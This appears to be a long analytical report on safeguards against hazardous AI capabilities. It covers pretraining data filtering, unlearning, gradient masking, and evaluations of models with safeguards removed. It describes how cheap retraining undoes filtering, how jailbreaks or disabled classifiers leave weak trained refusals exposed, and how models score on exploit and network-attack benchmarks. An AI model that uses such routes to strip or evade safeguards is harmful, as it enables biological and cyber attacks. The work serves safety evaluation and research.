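Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect at Anthropic. They trained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents, one model on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. With their chosen filter, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, while scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. The filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. By the same calculation, the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed half of that advantage on the shortcut-resistant questions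 and more than four-fifths with fill-in scoring.

The two results are hard to compare directly. A model that scores 33.7% knows only about 12% of the answers, so Anthropic's filter had little knowledge to remove, and a small error could change the result noticeably. Anthropic also tried several filtering thresholds and reported the 33% reduction for the one it selected, so the effect may look slightly larger than it would in a fresh experiment.

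Chen and colleagues also found it difficult to judge a filter before training a model on its output. They had no labelled documents, so they asked Claude to write harmful and harmless ones. A large Claude model with written instructions classified these better than any other method. But when the team added it to the filter as a second check, a model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than one trained without any filter. The team suspects that real web pages differ too much from the artificial examples, and left the question of retraining to future work.

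OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025. According to the *gpt oss* model card, OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, using the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o. It also roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested whether reducing the biology data in gpt-oss's training had affected its performance on biology. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that did about equally well on general tests but was trained without that reduction. After training both models to stop refusing, they expected o4-mini to do better on biology. The two scored about the same, and the team concluded that the reduction had made no substantial difference.

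Halving a dataset is much milder than removing it. If 200 documents explain a laboratory technique, 100 remain, which may be plenty for a large model trained on trillions of tokens to learn it. *Deep Ignorance* tried to remove every relevant document and accepted the loss of many harmless ones.

The comparison is also less controlled than the other two, because gpt-oss and o4-mini are separate products, while O'Brien's and Chen's teams each trained models that differed only in their data. A difference in size or later training could have hidden an effect of the missing biology text. OpenAI's result is therefore a reason to doubt light filtering, but it doesn't contradict the finding that thorough filtering works. Wallace and colleagues also saw a possible benefit, since attackers might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology data if the extra data made so little difference.

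### Filtering viruses out of protein models

Protein language models train on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as other language models train on words. Biologists use them to predict a protein's structure or the effect of a mutation. Developers usually publish the weights, and some leave viral data out of the training set as a precaution. Evo 2's developers, who built a similar model for genomes, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells.

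Earlier research gave reasons to doubt this precaution. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Weight Genome Language Model Safeguards*, improved some of Evo 2's abilities with viruses by training it on the excluded genomes. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that fine-tuning could sometimes restore excluded knowledge quickly. But there was no unfiltered Evo 2 with which to measure how much capability the filter had removed.

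*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) compares ESM-2 models trained with and without viral proteins, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute. The widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the sequences. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.1% of the sequences.

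At every size, the filtered models became worse at filling in hidden amino acids in viral proteins, but their performance on other proteins barely changed. The two largest also became worse at predicting the effects of mutations. For that test, the team correlated each model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. In the 3-billion-parameter models, removing all viral proteins lowered the average correlation for viruses by 0.124.

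The effect of filtering grew with model size because larger models learn more from the data they have. Between the smallest and largest models, correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered versions and by 0.071 for those trained without viral data. On other proteins, both versions gained about 0.23. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found the same trend in ordinary language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters.

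The effect of filtering varied widely between virus families. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about three-quarters of the damage to the largest model's predictions of hidden amino acids. They were also the only family for which the team could be confident that filtering had worsened the mutation predictions, and some others showed almost no change. Wider filters had diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, removing 42 times as many sequences made the damage only 1.6 times as large. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so the exact differences between sizes are uncertain.

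The team then trained the filtered models on the viral proteins they had missed. On average, the models caught up with unfiltered ones of the same size, at the price of a small loss on other proteins. The most expensive case, at 3 billion parameters, took between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs, where one exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations. The price follows from a simple formula:

*cost = calculations needed / calculations per hour × hourly price*

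The team estimates that one H100, a chip commonly used to train AI models, performs about 1.2 exaFLOPs an hour in practice and costs $4 an hour to rent. Performing 24 exaFLOPs, the upper figure, therefore takes about 20 hours and costs $79.

Restoring the same skill in a model with 650 million parameters cost about $15, so the cost rose with size, and the team thinks it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. If it kept rising at the same rate, restoring the skill in a model 100 times larger than the biggest one tested would cost very roughly $1,000 to $16,000. This projection goes so far beyond the sizes tested that it is little more than a guess, but many small organisations could afford even the upper figure.

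### Why the two results need not conflict

*Deep Ignorance* presents filtering as a durable safeguard by the standards of its field, while the protein study concludes that it does not hold up against retraining on a modest budget. The table compares the retraining tests behind these judgements, with shares of pretraining calculated from each study's token counts.

| | *Deep Ignorance* | Maiwald and colleagues |
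|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 6.9 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
| Retraining budget | 305 million tokens | 1.3 billion tokens |
| Budget as a share of pretraining | 0.06% | 0.4% |
| Computing cost | About $50 | Under $80 |
| Skill tested | Answering biology questions | Predicting features of viral proteins |
| Main standard of comparison | Defences added after pretraining | An unfiltered model of the same size |
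| Outcome | Gap to the unfiltered model remained | Average gap closed |

The $50 is Maiwald and colleagues' estimate for one retraining run in *Deep Ignorance*, about ten hours on one chip at $5 an hour. The two studies give fairly similar prices for a serious attempt to undo filtering. Their conclusions sound different because O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with defences that fail almost immediately. A defence that costs an attacker $50 to remove is 25 times as resistant as one that costs $2, but it is still very cheap to defeat.

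The additional training in *Deep Ignorance* was also a smaller share of pretraining. To catch up, the largest protein model needed an amount equal to about 0.25% to 0.4% of its pretraining, at least four times the share in *Deep Ignorance*. The comparison is rough because a token of text and a single amino acid carry different amounts of information, but the filtered language models might also have caught up with more training.

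Neither price includes the cost of the data. An attacker can download viral protein sequences from public databases, already sorted by virus, so computing is most of the cost for a protein model. Good text about weapons is harder to find, and a person without training may be unable to tell whether it is accurate. If collecting that text cost $30,000, the $50 for computing would be a tiny part of the total. Filtering a language model's training data could then stop a poorly resourced attacker, even though filtering a protein model's data would not.

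The experiments also tested different skills. The team trained the protein models on the same kind of sequence it later tested, and one test was the training task itself. Regaining the missing capability was harder for the language models, because they were trained on scientific papers and then had to answer differently worded exam questions about them.

Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the data. One of their results supports controlling the data. When a filter removed only some virus families, the model got worse mainly on those families, so it had not learned to predict them from the others. An attacker without the withheld sequences would therefore have trouble restoring the skill. For most viruses, governments and databases would have to restrict sequences that are now public and that biologists who study disease depend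 on.

### O'Brien's reassessment

Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work in *Deep Ignorance*, wrote in autumn 2026 that the paper may have been too optimistic. It reported filtering's weaknesses but mainly emphasised what filtering could achieve. O'Brien now thinks it should have stressed that filtering is insufficient for open-weight models, because attackers can retrain them or supply the missing information.

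Progress in AI agents had changed O'Brien's mind about how much those attacks matter. In 2025, supplying text to a model had seemed a minor threat, since anyone who could find the text could read it. By late 2026, O'Brien already knew how to program but was still getting a great deal of help from a team of Claude agents that ran experiments around the clock. Similarly, an agent might help an attacker a great deal by carrying out work based on documents the attacker already has.

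O'Brien worried that companies were treating filtering as a complete solution, and urged developers of open-weight models to invest in safeguards that also stop a model from learning or reasoning about a hazardous topic later. No such safeguard can yet withstand a determined attacker. Circuit breaking, for example, failed when models were retrained.

Readers disagreed about whether companies were making this mistake. One had seen few open-weight developers say much about filtering and asked which companies O'Brien meant. Another thought the concern was misplaced because companies that advertise filtering usually release weak models. O'Brien pointed to Moonshot, which had said it filtered the data for its highly capable Kimi K3.1 Pro. The reader replied that the version whose weights Moonshot planned to publish might be much less capable than the one it was demonstrating. A third reader had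 become more hopeful about filtering.

Those who replied mostly discussed how companies use filtering, and none disputed that retraining or supplied text can defeat it. O'Brien's new position is compatible with the original measurements. Filtering still takes less than 1% of the compute of a training run and makes an attacker do more work than any defence the team compared it with. Whether the extra work would stop anyone depends largely on how hard it is to get the missing text, which neither study measured.

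## How far hazardous knowledge can be separated from general knowledge

An ideal safeguard would lower a model's score on hazardous questions to the level of guessing and leave all its other scores unchanged. Real safeguards fall short because hazardous and ordinary work share facts, methods and reasoning. For example, developing a vaccine and developing a weapon both require knowing how a virus enters a cell.

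When the Center for AI Safety built WMDP, it sorted knowledge into three levels. The lowest is general biology and general computer security, which a safeguard should preserve. The highest is instructions for weapons and major attacks. WMDP covers the middle level, which includes expert virology, and the Center expected that removing that level from a model would also remove the hazards above it. This approach works only if removing the middle level leaves most of the lowest level intact.

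### What a broad average hides

RMU, the Center's unlearning method, lowered the average MMLU scores of three models by only one to two points. The Center also published scores from before and after RMU for four individual subjects close to the hazards.

| MMLU subject | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 52.4% → 25.9% | 57.2% → 22.3% | 50.0% → 34.3% |
| Computer security | 65.0% → 45.0% | 84.0% → 46.0% | 80.0% → 58.0% |
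| College biology | 68.1% → 63.2% | 88.9% → 84.0% | 82.6% → 81.3% |
| College computer science | 50.0% → 49.0% | 63.0% → 57.0% | 64.0% → 67.0% |

In virology, two of the three models scored about as well as guessing after RMU, although the Center describes the lost knowledge as introductory. Corrected for guessing, the share of virology questions Yi-34B could answer fell from about 43% to zero. In computer security, it fell from 79% to 28%. If all 57 MMLU subjects counted equally, these two losses would lower the model's average score by only 1.3 points.

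All three models lost more points on ordinary computer security questions than on WMDP's hazardous cyber questions. Yi-34B, for example, dropped 38 points on the ordinary questions and 21 on the hazardous ones. Its ordinary score started at 84%, so it had more room to drop, but the model would still have become much less useful to a company's IT staff.

The damage was much smaller in college biology and college computer science, which are further from the hazardous topics. A retention test is therefore most informative when its questions lie just outside the restricted area, such as how to diagnose a viral infection or configure a firewall. EleutherAI's filtered models lost at most 1.7 points on MMLU overall, but they could have lost more in subjects close to the filtered material.

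The three older methods that the Center tried on Zephyr-7B were no more precise. Each lowered the virology score by 12 to 15 points, and one lowered it by 15 but the WMDP biology score by only 4.

Some of the damage came from the text RMU used to preserve general knowledge. The Center had collected general biology papers for this, but found that RMU worked better with Wikipedia articles, which differ more from the hazardous text. Text closer to virology could protect the model's knowledge of the field, but it also risked reteaching some of what RMU was meant to remove.

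A different check, using the biology papers, gave a more favourable result than the virology scores. The Center measured the size of Yi-34B's internal activity on these papers and found it roughly the same before and after RMU. But it had excluded papers containing keywords from WMDP's biology topics, so the check left out much of the borderline material where damage was most likely.

Other subjects are easier to separate. The Center also tried RMU on physics, law and economics, which it chose partly because they are relatively distinct from the rest of MMLU. Removing physics knowledge lowered the physics scores sharply but changed the mathematics scores only a little.

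### Removing cyber material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October 2026, offers a comparison at a much larger scale. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training. K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as EleutherAI's filtered models.

Moonshot noticed that its model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced this to security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and in the reinforcement learning tasks. Moonshot removed it from both stages before the open-weight release and kept the general coding tasks.

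Moonshot compared the released Kimi K3.1 Pro with a version trained without the step meant to remove hacking skills. In the test, a model gets three attempts to write a working exploit for each of a set of recently disclosed flaws in real software. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores for both versions and for two other open-weight models.

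| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Without the removal, the new training raised the score by 57.2 points over K3. The removal undid 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. The security material therefore accounts for only a small part of the improvement, unless Moonshot failed to find much of it. Most of the rest probably came from general coding skill, which Moonshot said it had retained, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). A model that can read a large program, guess where a fault lies and test the guess many times already has many of the skills needed for exploit work.

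The effect looks larger when measured by failures, since the removal doubled the share of tasks the model could not solve, from 9.5% to 19%. Moonshot also removed material only from later training, so the model kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. Thorough filtering from the start might have had a much bigger effect.

The test may also be small. All four scores match a whole number of tasks out of 21 (19, 18, 17 and 7), although a larger test could produce the same percentages. If there are 21 tasks, the removal lowered the model's score by only two, which could easily be chance. The improvement over K3 would be ten tasks, which is much harder to attribute to luck.

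Outsiders cannot settle this because Moonshot has not published the test. NIST, the US standards institute, assessed the earlier K3 on a public benchmark of 41 recent flaws in a browser component. Running both versions of K3.1 Pro on such a benchmark would give a more reliable comparison, but only Moonshot has the version without the removal.

It is also uncertain whether the removal harmed ordinary programming. Moonshot reports that the released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. This shows that the released model codes well, but an evaluator would need the other version's score on the same test to tell whether the removal made it worse. Preferably, the evaluator would also compare the two versions on tasks near the boundary, such as repairing a security flaw.

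Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would advance the frontier of cyber capability, a more modest goal than making the model poor at hacking. It says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. On Moonshot's own test, the removal moved the model from above DeepSeek's open-weight model to below it. A small reduction can be enough to meet a relative standard like this, even if the remaining capability is high.

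The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured some of that remaining capability on simulated corporate networks. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes K3.1 Pro as the first open-weight model to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 from June. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack on the simplest network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. Neither broke into the hardest network, although two newer OpenAI models had.

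There were too few attempts to rank the two models. The results also do not show what the removal achieved, because AISI had no version of K3.1 Pro without it for comparison, and they are not a check on Moonshot's own scores. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, notes that AISI did not test exploit development and that the networks had no active defenders.

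The results give a rough idea of how far the removal could have set the model back. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at offensive cyber tasks. K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, near the short end of that range. If the removal had greatly weakened the model on these tasks, the delay would probably have been longer.

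### The reconstruction argument

Some critics of removal think it will stop working once models are capable enough, however carefully developers do it. They argue that a model could work out the missing knowledge from the knowledge that remains:

1. Hazardous knowledge mostly follows from general facts and methods, given enough reasoning.
2. A sufficiently capable model can do this reasoning, even when the user describes a goal without naming the hazardous topic.
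3. Developers have to keep the general facts and the ability to reason, because the model would be of little use without them.
4. Removing the hazardous documents will therefore not stop a sufficiently capable model from helping.

Suppose a developer removed every document about hollandaise from a model's training data but kept those about mayonnaise, egg proteins and melted butter. If a user asked for a warm sauce made of butter and egg yolk, the model could infer that yolk will hold the fat and water together, as it does in mayonnaise, and that too much heat will curdle it. It might then describe something close to hollandaise without having seen the name.

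The claim that developers must keep general knowledge is the hardest to dispute. A model that knew no chemistry or biology would be useless to a hospital, and one that could not reason about programs would lose one of its main commercial uses. The losses in virology and computer security under RMU show that even a safeguard with a narrower target can remove useful knowledge.

The claim that hazardous knowledge follows from general knowledge is more doubtful. Someone can work out that a sauce will split if it gets too hot, but nobody can deduce the year the World Health Organization was founded. Much practical detail is similarly hard to deduce, because people discovered it by trying many things and noting what worked.

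Withholding details protects more when people can't test each guess separately. Imagine a recipe with five unknown details and four plausible settings for each, which gives 4⁵, or 1,024, possible combinations. A cook who can check each detail separately needs at most 20 trials, while one who learns only whether the finished dish worked might need all 1,024.

A model can fill gaps in its knowledge more easily in programming than in laboratory work. It can run its code, read the error and try again within seconds, so it can learn by trial and error much of what it could not deduce. Laboratory experiments may take days or weeks, and a failure often does not reveal which step went wrong. A language model also depends on someone to do the physical work and describe the result accurately.

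This is one reason to expect biology to separate from general knowledge better than cybersecurity does. Another is that specialised biological facts tend to appear in a limited set of papers, while the skills behind a cyberattack appear throughout ordinary code. Hu and colleagues' word search also supports this expectation, since it matched far fewer of WMDP's cyber questions than its biology questions.

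The training experiments fit this pattern. EleutherAI's filters reduced one measure of hazardous biology knowledge to about chance, while Moonshot's K3.1 Pro still solved 81% of its exploit tasks. But EleutherAI's models were far smaller, and Moonshot did not filter from the start of training, so the difference between biology and cybersecurity may explain only part of the gap.

In experiments so far, by Maiwald and colleagues on protein models and by Rathi and Radford on language models, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models has widened as models get larger. If larger models were better at reconstructing the missing knowledge, the gap would be expected to shrink.

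Those models are small, however, and the tests did not let them reason at length before answering. A large model that can spend hours on a problem, run calculations and read related papers might reverse the trend. The results are therefore evidence against reconstruction in small models, but weak evidence about the large models that critics worry about.

An attacker may not need a model to reconstruct knowledge that was left out of its training data, because someone who can find the missing papers can put them in the prompt. Reconstruction adds most to the danger when the text is hard to find. In biology, the hardest material to find may often be unwritten practical detail, which is also difficult to derive by reasoning.

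The argument is strongest for cybersecurity, where much of the knowledge follows from how programs work and a model can test its own guesses. For biology, it is a reason not to rely on removal indefinitely, but removal may still be useful now.

### Confining hazardous knowledge to a removable part

Filtering training data requires a developer to decide which documents to exclude, and the decision is often wrong. A medical article may contain a few paragraphs of hazardous detail, so keeping it leaves that detail in the training data, while deleting it also removes useful medical information. Some researchers instead train the model on everything but direct the unwanted knowledge into a small part of the network, which they delete after training.

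Some training methods limit which weights a passage can change by controlling the gradient, the set of numbers that determines how training adjusts each weight. If the software sets the gradient to zero for some weights, the passage doesn't change them.

*Gradient Routing* (2024) tried an early form of this on a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. It directed what the model learned from 20 word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", into a reserved part of the network. After deletion and some retraining on virology text, the model's loss was 0.182 higher on hazardous biology text and 0.032 higher on general educational text. The loss is an average over all tokens:

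*loss = average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next*

An increase of 0.182 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability about 17% lower than before, compared with about 3% lower on general text. The effect was selective, but it fell far short of removing the knowledge completely.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic and several partner institutions, develops the approach further. In its version, called selective gradient masking, the developer sorts the text into three groups and trains the model differently on each.

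| Text | Reserved part while the model predicts | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly on the unwanted topic | Active | Only the reserved part |
| Clearly on other topics | Switched off | Only the rest of the network |
| Uncertain | Active | All of them |

The developer switches off the reserved part on ordinary text during training, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Once training is over, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

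The method differs most from filtering in how it handles the uncertain group. If a filter misses a hazardous document, the document stays in the training data and the model learns from it as usual. With gradient masking, the reserved part has already learned about the unwanted topic, so it tends to absorb most of what the model learns from the missed document. Shilov and colleagues saw this in the gradients, which were much larger in the reserved weights when the model processed unlabelled text on the unwanted topic.

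They measured how much got through by training small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge:

*leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to do equally well / unlabelled Spanish tokens the masked model read*

In one run, the labels missed a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage, which is the ratio of the second number to the first, was therefore about 0.7%. For a filter, leakage is 100% by definition. In the largest model, with 64 million parameters, leakage after deletion stayed at or below 2% even when the labels missed up to 40% of the Spanish text. Leakage was lower in larger models than in smaller ones.

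Two languages are unusually easy to tell apart, so the team also tried to remove biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They measured the model's loss separately on biology, on the neighbouring subjects of medicine, chemistry and the environment, and on general topics such as history and geography. Separate measurements show damage to the neighbouring subjects that an MMLU average can hide by including unrelated ones.

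One study compared masking with two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, and the strict filter also removed those on neighbouring subjects. The model trained with the weak filter was slightly worse at medicine, chemistry and the environment than a model trained on everything, even though the filter had left the articles on those subjects in place. This is direct evidence that those subjects share knowledge with biology.

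Masking removed more biology than either filter. On neighbouring subjects, the model trained with masking scored between the two filtered models, so it had kept some medicine and chemistry that the strict filter would have removed. It also learned general topics more slowly, as if it had been trained with about 5% to 6% less computation.

The removed biology was also fairly hard to restore. The masked model needed retraining on 92 million tokens of biology text to match the unfiltered model's loss on biology. The strictly filtered model needed the same amount, the weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and a model treated with RMU needed only 13 million. Part of masking's small advantage over the weak filter may reflect the masked model's weaker general performance. In the later stages of retraining, it recovered at about the same rate as a weakly filtered model that was equally weak on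 general topics.

These results come from very small models and harmless stand-ins for hazardous knowledge. The models were too weak for WMDP to give meaningful scores, so Shilov and colleagues measured loss instead, which may not predict success at a real task. The experiment also removed all of biology. A developer who wanted to keep ordinary virology and remove only its most dangerous parts would have to divide the material much more finely, in a subject whose facts are more closely connected. Shilov and colleagues expect that users could still supply the missing information in a prompt, as they can with a model trained on filtered data.

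*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several removable modules, each for a different dual-use capability, in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Its method, GRAM, matched data filtering at removing the chosen capabilities and keeping the others. It did far better than filtering when only some of the text was labeled, and the separation improved as the models grew.

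With such modules, a developer could train one model and give different users different parts of it. A vaccine laboratory could receive the virology module while the public version ran without it. For an open-weight release, the developer could delete the module before publishing the weights.

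## Tests of the same model with safeguards on and off

Moonshot could measure the effect of its removal step because it had a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without that step. Developers of closed models can make a similar comparison more easily by switching off the safeguards on a finished model. Some give outside testers versions with the safeguards off before release.

### Changing only the safeguards

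Evaluators give the same tasks to several versions of one model that differ only in their safeguards. If the versions behave differently, the safeguards are the likely cause:

*effect of the safeguards = share of hazardous tasks completed with them off − share completed with them on*

Researchers can measure what a model's safeguards do by testing the model with them on and then off. Comparing it with a different model that has no safeguards would be less informative, because the second model might also be more capable to begin with.

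Classifiers suit this design because they run outside the model, so switching them off doesn't change its weights. Refusals are harder to isolate because training builds them into the weights. To remove them, the developer needs a version trained differently, which could also change the model's skill. Anthropic, for example, used a "helpful-only" version of Claude Opus 5.5, with reduced safety training, to test how well the model could run a simulated covert influence campaign. An ordinary version might have refused, which would have shown little about its ability. The helpful-only version did better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1.

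SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* compared an OpenAI model without safeguards with the safeguarded version that OpenAI planned to launch. On one high-risk task, the unprotected version set a new record and the launch version refused outright. Comparing only these two versions shows that the safeguards worked as a whole, but not whether the refusal came from the model or from a classifier.

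### GPT-6.2 Astra with and without its classifiers

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) separates the effect of trained refusals from that of classifiers. In the three weeks before OpenAI released the model on November 17, SecureBio tested several versions built from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights. One version, called railfree, had neither trained refusals for biology nor biological classifiers. Another had the trained refusals but not the classifiers, and three had the full safeguards of the public product. The table shows how often each version refused on one set of high-risk biology tasks.

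| Version | Trained refusals | Biological classifiers | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railfree | No | Off | 0% |
| Classifiers off, early | Yes | Off | 2.1% |
| Classifiers off, updated | Yes | Off | 100% |
| Production (three versions) | Yes | On | 100% |

The early result surprised SecureBio because previous models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused every such request with their classifiers off. SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated versions a week later.

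The production versions refused every request because their classifiers blocked them, so testing only the finished product would not have revealed that there was almost no second layer of defence. SecureBio points out that a user might get past the classifiers with a jailbreak, or a developer might switch them off for a trusted customer. In either case, the model's own refusals are the next defence.

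A rough calculation shows how much the second layer can matter:

*share of hazardous requests that succeed = share the classifiers miss × share of those the model answers*

Suppose a persistent user finds wordings that get 5% of hazardous requests past the classifiers. If the model refuses only 2.1% of the requests that reach it, about 4.9% of all the hazardous requests succeed, and if it refuses 95%, about 0.25% succeed. This assumes the classifiers and the model fail independently, which is optimistic, because a request disguised well enough to fool a classifier may fool the model too.

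The updated version's perfect record is limited evidence that the repair was general, because SecureBio measured it on the same task set that had exposed the fault, and OpenAI knew about the fault when it supplied the update. A new set of requests would be a better test. Even then, a perfect record on a limited number of requests would leave some doubt. If the model refused all of 100 independent requests, its true rate of giving help could still be as high as about 3%.

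OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes a stricter measure for attacks that adapt over several messages. The attacker gets *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it never gives unsafe help in any of them. A model that responds safely 99% of the time would pass 50 independent attempts only about 61% of the time. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without the production classifiers, so the results describe only the model itself.

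Counting refusals also takes some judgement. The early version of GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes replaced the dangerous part of a request with something harmless and kept helping. SecureBio accepted that this can reduce the direct risk, but noted that the same help might apply to the original, harmful request. Counting these replies as safe would have made the model look better protected than it was.

### Scores that leave out refusals

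SecureBio also wanted to know what the model could do when it did answer. It therefore reports refusal-corrected scores on its knowledge tests:

*refusal-corrected score = right answers / (all questions − refused questions)*

If a model refuses 80 of 200 questions and gets 72 of the other 120 right, its refusal-corrected score is 60%, which estimates the model's ability. A user who asked all 200 questions would get right answers to only 36% of them. A model with strong safeguards could therefore have a very high corrected score and be almost useless to someone with hazardous questions.

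The correction works well only if the refused questions are about as hard as the others. If the model in the example would have got 30% of the refused questions right, its score on the full set would have been 48%, not 60%. If a model refuses every question, testers can't calculate a corrected score and need a version without the safeguards.

The early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with classifiers off scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, nearly three times the expert baseline and about three points above GPT-6 Astra. It also scored about 61% on a newer edition that is harder to pass with test-taking shortcuts, which suggests that shortcuts explain little of its score on the original. Four pre-release versions scored between about 59% and 62% on the original test. The safeguards apparently changed whether the model answered but had little effect on its underlying knowledge.

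Other results were mixed. The model did modestly better than GPT-6 Astra on a test about human pathogens but worse on molecular biology and highly specialised biological knowledge. In another test, agents had to reproduce published biological AI tools from the scientific papers about them. The railfree version scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the tools, exceeding the published baseline in some cases.

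On the high-risk task set, the railfree version, which has no safeguards, scored 69.8%, slightly below the railfree GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. The production versions refused every task, so the safeguards lowered the model's score from about 70% to zero. The public version's refusals are therefore not evidence that the underlying model lacks the capability. Someone who stole the weights and removed the refusals would probably recover most of that performance.

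### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Any skilled user can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to estimate the most capability an attacker could get from it. They removed its refusals and trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, then compared the result with closed and open-weight models.

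The specially trained gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its High threshold in both domains. Wallace and colleagues concluded that, compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available but did not substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

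The argument from o3 is that if o3 is below the threshold, a weaker model must be too. This holds if OpenAI rated o3 correctly and the tests rank models in order of real danger. It also covers only the methods OpenAI had in 2025, and someone with the same weights can now use newer training methods and better tools.

The baseline for the comparison with open-weight models changes as new models are released. Now that Kimi K3.1 Pro is available, a developer could repeat the comparison using a model far more capable than gpt-oss and again conclude that it did not advance the frontier. The comparison with o3 is more useful for judging a new release because its baseline is fixed.

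### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. They compared it with US closed models whose system-level safeguards were off, so that refusals would not hide what those models could do (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack a simulated network.

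K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, the benchmark of 41 recent browser flaws. GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June, scored 24%. Scores include credit for progress towards a working exploit. K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice, while the most cyber-capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

The simulated corporate network had about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest US models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models in earlier tests had managed six and seven.

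One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. If the rate were 10%, an attacker who could make 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 88% of the time. A real network might not allow that many attempts. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route to the goal.

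CAISI also places models on a common scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so a lead of about 120 points doubles the odds. K3's score was less certain than the other models' scores because Moonshot's hosting arrangements restricted the testing and only ExploitBench contributed to the estimate.

The assessment concluded that K3 was significantly below the most recent frontier models in cyber capability. But an attacker in July would have been choosing between K3, whose safeguards allowed the cyber tasks, and the public versions of closed models, which had their safeguards on. The assessment gives no scores for those public versions. If their safeguards blocked most attempts, K3 could have been more useful to an attacker despite being the weaker model.

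### From scores to a risk judgement

Someone at the company has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, based on what the test results together imply about a real attack. A test score does not determine that decision. For example, OpenAI rated o3 below High even though the model had outperformed most experts on practical virology questions.

OpenAI links many of its tests to particular thresholds. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists one group of biological tests for High capability, another for Critical, and a separate set of "informational" assessments. According to the results quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both models reached Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Scores fell slightly on the High-level biology tests and showed a small net gain on the Critical-level ones. Mowshowitz doubted that either model deserved a Critical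 rating in biology, but was not confident.

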